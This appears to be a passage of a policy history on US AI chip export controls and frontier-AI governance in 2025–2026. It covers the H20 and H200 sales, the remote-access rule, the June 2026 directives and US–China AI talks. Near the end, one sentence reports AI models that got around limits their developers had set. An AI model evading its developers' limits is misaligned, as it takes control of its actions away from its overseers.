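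Buchanan, who was still at Johns Hopkins in 2026, has moved towards compulsory safety rules. In office he defended voluntary tests and left it to a later administration to decide whether to require them. In May 2026 he and Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, called in The New York Times for tighter chip controls and mandatory safety audits of frontier models, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-Ball-Buchanan-Bipartisan-AI-Security-May-2026* (2026).

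Chhabra's post at Anthropic is confirmed up to February 2026. Later that year the company hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its first chief global affairs officer. His job includes relations with the US government, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. Chhabra may therefore no longer be the company's main representative in Washington.

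In September 2025 Chhabra told ChinaTalk that he expected "transformative capabilities" within three years, and he seemed to put the chance at 60 or 70 percent. He wanted tighter controls on the parts and servicing of chipmaking machines. He also talked about misuse. Anthropic had estimated that its model could repeat the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax for less than fifty cents, and it had worked with the government's nuclear weapons agency on software to catch users seeking dangerous help. Chhabra's published work at CSET had focused on competition and alliances. In the interview he argued for a lead over China, safeguards and rapid progress, all of which also suit his employer.

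Khan joined the Institute for Progress after his government jobs, and Matheny and Alstott were still at RAND after Trump took office. Whether all three held those posts in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

### No physicists

Biden's staff left the White House in January 2025, and Trump gave David Feith the senior director's job that Chhabra had once held. Trump fired Feith in April after meeting the far-right activist Laura Loomer, according to The Wire China, and the administration later closed Feith's directorate. In July the State Department shut the technology office that Seth Center had helped to set up. The Commerce bureau that writes export rules lost at least 30 percent of the staff who worked on export policy and licenses. A former official compared the result to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists".

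Feith's case makes it harder to blame later changes on the loss of the CSET group. The career summary in his Senate Banking Committee testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026), includes neither CSET nor the commission, yet he argued that export controls were important to keeping America's advantages. Trump had found somebody outside the group who held much the same view of China, and then got rid of him. Hawkish specialists were still available, but the president no longer seemed to want their advice.

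### From the H20 to the H200

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was dropping Biden's worldwide limits on chip exports, which were due to apply that month. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had campaigned against them because he wanted American chips to become the world's standard.

The administration was at first stricter than Biden on sales to China. In April it restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 thresholds. But in July it lifted the ban, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, objected that officials were comparing the H20 with the best American chips. He thought they should compare it with the best chip China could make in large numbers, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize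 decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* explains.

In December Trump went much further and allowed sales of the H200, the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation. By Nvidia's published figures, the H200 scores about 15,800 on the measure the Biden team devised, more than three times the threshold of 4,800. Sullivan told The Wire China that his rules would not have allowed the sale. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* called the decision a marked break with both Trump's first administration and Biden's.

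In January 2026, a Commerce Department rule replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case decisions. Chinese buyers must screen their customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The US government takes 25 percent of the revenue.

Trump relaxed the controls on chips but kept those on chipmaking machines, and in August 2025 he added license requirements for equipment going to the Chinese plants of Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix. This brought American policy closer to Khan and Flynn's 2020 paper, which had proposed selling China chips but not the machines to make them, though nothing suggests that his officials had the paper in mind. Khan and Flynn also wanted to keep chips from the Chinese military, which is hard to do once a company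 with military ties has bought them.

Khan himself doesn't accept the argument for selling such chips. In 2025 Trump said he might approve a version of the B300, a newer Nvidia chip, with 30 to 50 percent less performance. Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher, pointed out that a B300 would outperform an H100 even at half its performance. Khan told The Wire China that selling unlimited numbers would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy", because buyers could make up for weaker chips by buying more. His old paper assumed that China's dependence on American chips gave America leverage. He now seems to care more about what China could do with the chips in the meantime.

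McGuire gave a different reply to Sacks at the Council's briefing. He agreed that America should spread its technology around the world, but said that American chips running Chinese models in Chinese data centers would help China's companies compete for the same customers. This is a better answer than saying China will eventually replace Nvidia, since Sacks could accept that prediction and still want Nvidia to sell to China until then.

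### Why Trump relaxed the controls

The Wire China describes export controls under Trump as bargaining chips in trade talks, and some were used that way. In May 2025 the administration restricted chip-design software after China held back rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers need, and lifted the restriction in July when some shipments resumed.

Rush Doshi, a China specialist who had worked on Biden's NSC, told the Council's briefing that neither the H20 nor the H200 decision was part of a trade. China hadn't asked for the H20, and Trump approved the H200 weeks after he and Xi Jinping had settled their deal on soybeans and minerals. Doshi thought lobbying inside and outside the administration was the main cause. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, could take his case straight to the president, which few executives can do.

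Sullivan attributes the reversal more to Trump. He had expected the new administration to keep refining the controls, since Trump's first administration had started them, and the reversal somewhat surprised him. He now thinks Trump sees China in economic terms and cares more about a good personal relationship with Xi than about the technology competition. This explanation is convenient for Sullivan because it lets him avoid asking whether his own policy, which rested on executive action like the rest of Biden's AI policy, was too easy to undo.

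Many members of Congress wanted to restrict chip sales to China. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block chip exports to adversaries and ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for two years, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). In March the committee advanced a bill against chip smuggling, which its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, described as "about winning the AI Arms Race" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). By then most committee members from both parties saw AI as a competition with China, so that view had clearly survived without former CSET staff in the White House.

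### The committee's count

On 19 November 2026 Mast's committee published the government's licensing records. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 H200s and similar AMD chips to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million they had asked for, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The approved total is more than seventeen times the standard limit that Biden's last rule would have set for a friendly country such as Poland.

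Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* quotes McGuire calling it "astonishing" that more than 30 percent of the chips were for companies the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. His percentage is right, but the criticism is a little unfair to the licensing officers. Of the four companies he was counting, only Tencent was on the Pentagon's list when the officers approved the sales, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February, withdrew them, and put them back in June. Tencent's 150,000 chips are about 17 percent of the total, which is still a lot to approve for a company the Pentagon had listed since January 2025.

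The decision to approve H200 sales to China has changed American policy far more than it has changed the number of chips there. Chinese companies also needed their own government's permission, which it gave only in mid-2026. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, which amounts to fewer than 100,000 chips if they cost roughly $25,000 each. Nvidia has since stopped all H200 shipments to China, including those Washington had approved.

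### Chips that China rents

Three days before the committee published its count, Commerce tightened a different part of the policy. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centers abroad, which existing controls on chip sales did little to stop. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from Khan's employer, the Institute for Progress, that rented chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026.

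Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million points of computing power. The points are the Biden team's calculation score added up across all the chips, so 12 million equals about 760 H200s. A developer would need around forty times as many H200s to train a model with 10^26 operations in three months, so the rule covers clusters far smaller than the ones that train frontier models.

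The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data center needs permission if it later starts renting those chips to a Chinese company on this scale. Suppliers now also need licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials think smuggling is more likely.

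This is somewhat inconsistent with the H200 decision. Commerce had allowed Alibaba to buy 75,000 chips, about a hundred times the number that would now require a license if Alibaba rented them abroad. A government that mainly wanted to limit China's computing power would be unlikely to have approved the sale, although the policies don't strictly contradict each other, because officials can approve both sales and rentals.

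The table compares the main controls at the end of Biden's term with those in force in late November 2026.

| Control | January 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Restricted | Still restricted, with more licenses for foreign companies' plants in China |
| Nvidia's Blackwell chips | Banned | Still banned |
| H200 and AMD's MI325X | Banned | Case-by-case licenses and a 25% fee |
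| H20 and AMD's MI308 | No license needed | License needed; sales allowed since July 2025 |
| Limits on chips by country | Due to apply from May 2025 | Rescinded |
| Computing power rented abroad | Country limits would have made it harder | License needed for large amounts |

The new rule revives one of the aims of Biden's worldwide limits while formally abolishing them. Commerce officials said that the Treasury and the NSC had written and directed it, according to *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm Katten. So the push for tighter rules came from outside the Commerce Department, as it had under Biden, but from different people. Khan had listed access to cloud computing among the possible controls in 2021, but by 2026 anyone who followed the chip trade could see the gap in the rules. A scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore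 data center company suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips to China, had also pressured the government to act.

### Frontier risk returns

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in his first days in office and, on 23 January 2025, ordered officials to end Biden's other measures on advanced AI. His Action Plan that July described AI as a race that America would win by removing regulation. In June 2026 he issued two directives, which Klare interprets as a change of approach (*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026).

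Under the order of 2 June, the National Security Agency decides which AI systems count as "covered frontier models", and their developers can choose to let the government examine them before release. A memorandum four days later called for rigorous testing of AI used in national security. Klare counts the memorandum as a sign of caution, but part of it works against caution by letting the government cancel contracts with suppliers whose conduct is inconsistent with its policies. That provision followed a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance or to run autonomous weapons.

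The June order selects models by a secret test of their hacking ability, which is a better guide to danger than computing power, the measure in Biden's order. Unlike Biden's order, it requires nothing of the models' developers. Its voluntary testing looks more like the testing in Biden's October 2024 memorandum.

The AI Safety Institute, which Buchanan considered part of the foundation he was leaving, survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still tests models and has agreements with their developers. But the June order gives the standards agency that houses it only a right to be consulted. Buchanan's defense of his record is about half right, because the institution lasted but the next administration gave its most important decision to an intelligence agency.

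### Who wrote the 2026 directives

Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* summarises what is known about the drafting of the order. The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly led much of the work. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, reportedly pushed for the voluntary approach, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted faster action. Sacks delayed an earlier version. The NSC's cyber staff weren't central to the process.

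None of the senior people named in these accounts came from the commission or CSET, but junior officials usually write most of an order, and their names aren't public. One of Horizon's co-founders helped launch CSET, and Horizon has announced a new fellowship to quickly place AI security specialists in federal offices. People from this network could influence how agencies carry out the order even if they didn't help write it.

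Bessent's interest seems to have come from a particular model, Claude Mythos. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that it was extremely good at finding flaws in software, and Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks the same day. He and Vice President JD Vance had already questioned technology executives about the security of their models. The possibility that somebody could break into every bank at once would worry a treasury secretary even if he had never read about existential risk.

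Anthropic, Chhabra's employer, did have access to senior officials, since Wiles and Bessent met the company to discuss what to do about Mythos. But it had much less control over policy. The Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk", and in June the administration temporarily stopped it from selling its two most powerful models to foreigners. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau that writes export rules, said the restriction had not required review by other agencies. This treatment is evidence against the view that Anthropic steers federal policy through former officials.

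The ban also revived an idea from Biden's last chip rule, that America should control exports of AI models as well as chips. Biden's officials had planned a general licensing system, whereas Trump's officials restricted only two models from one company.

In September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is also voluntary, so it falls short of the mandatory audits Buchanan and Ball called for in May. Anthropic's signature is not evidence that Chhabra contributed to the text.

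The same month, America and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and to set up a channel for handling incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Bessent again did much of the work, focusing on the channel in the talks before the summit, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The governments haven't explained which incidents would count or what they would tell each other.

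In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement covered only nuclear weapons. Sullivan and some RAND researchers had wanted more talks of this kind, but Trump never presented the talks as a reason to slow down. He told reporters in September that America was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he didn't want to share its technology, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

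### What else changed

It is hard to tell whether the chip controls weakened because the six officials left, since other things changed too. Trump's priorities had shifted, as his first administration pioneered the controls that his second relaxed. Nvidia had far more money at stake in 2025 than in 2022, and its chief executive had influence with the president. China had also shown that it could hurt American manufacturers by withholding rare earths. Any of these could have weakened the controls even if Chhabra had still been at the NSC.

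The return of frontier-risk policy is equally hard to interpret. Officials in 2026 had seen Mythos, and Klare also mentions AI models that got around the limits their developers had set. Biden's staff had much less evidence to cite in 2023. Had they stayed in government, they might have acted a year earlier than Trump's officials did, or prepared tests that were ready when Mythos appeared, so the fact that Trump's officials eventually acted without them doesn't show that they were unnecessary.

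The closest thing to a fair comparison is between two proposals to sell Nvidia's chips. In 2023 the White House helped block the Commerce Department's proposal for a chip like the A800. When the H200 came up in 2025, the NSC's technology directorate, one of the offices best placed to object, no longer existed. But this time the president himself wanted the sale, so the directorate would probably have failed to block it.
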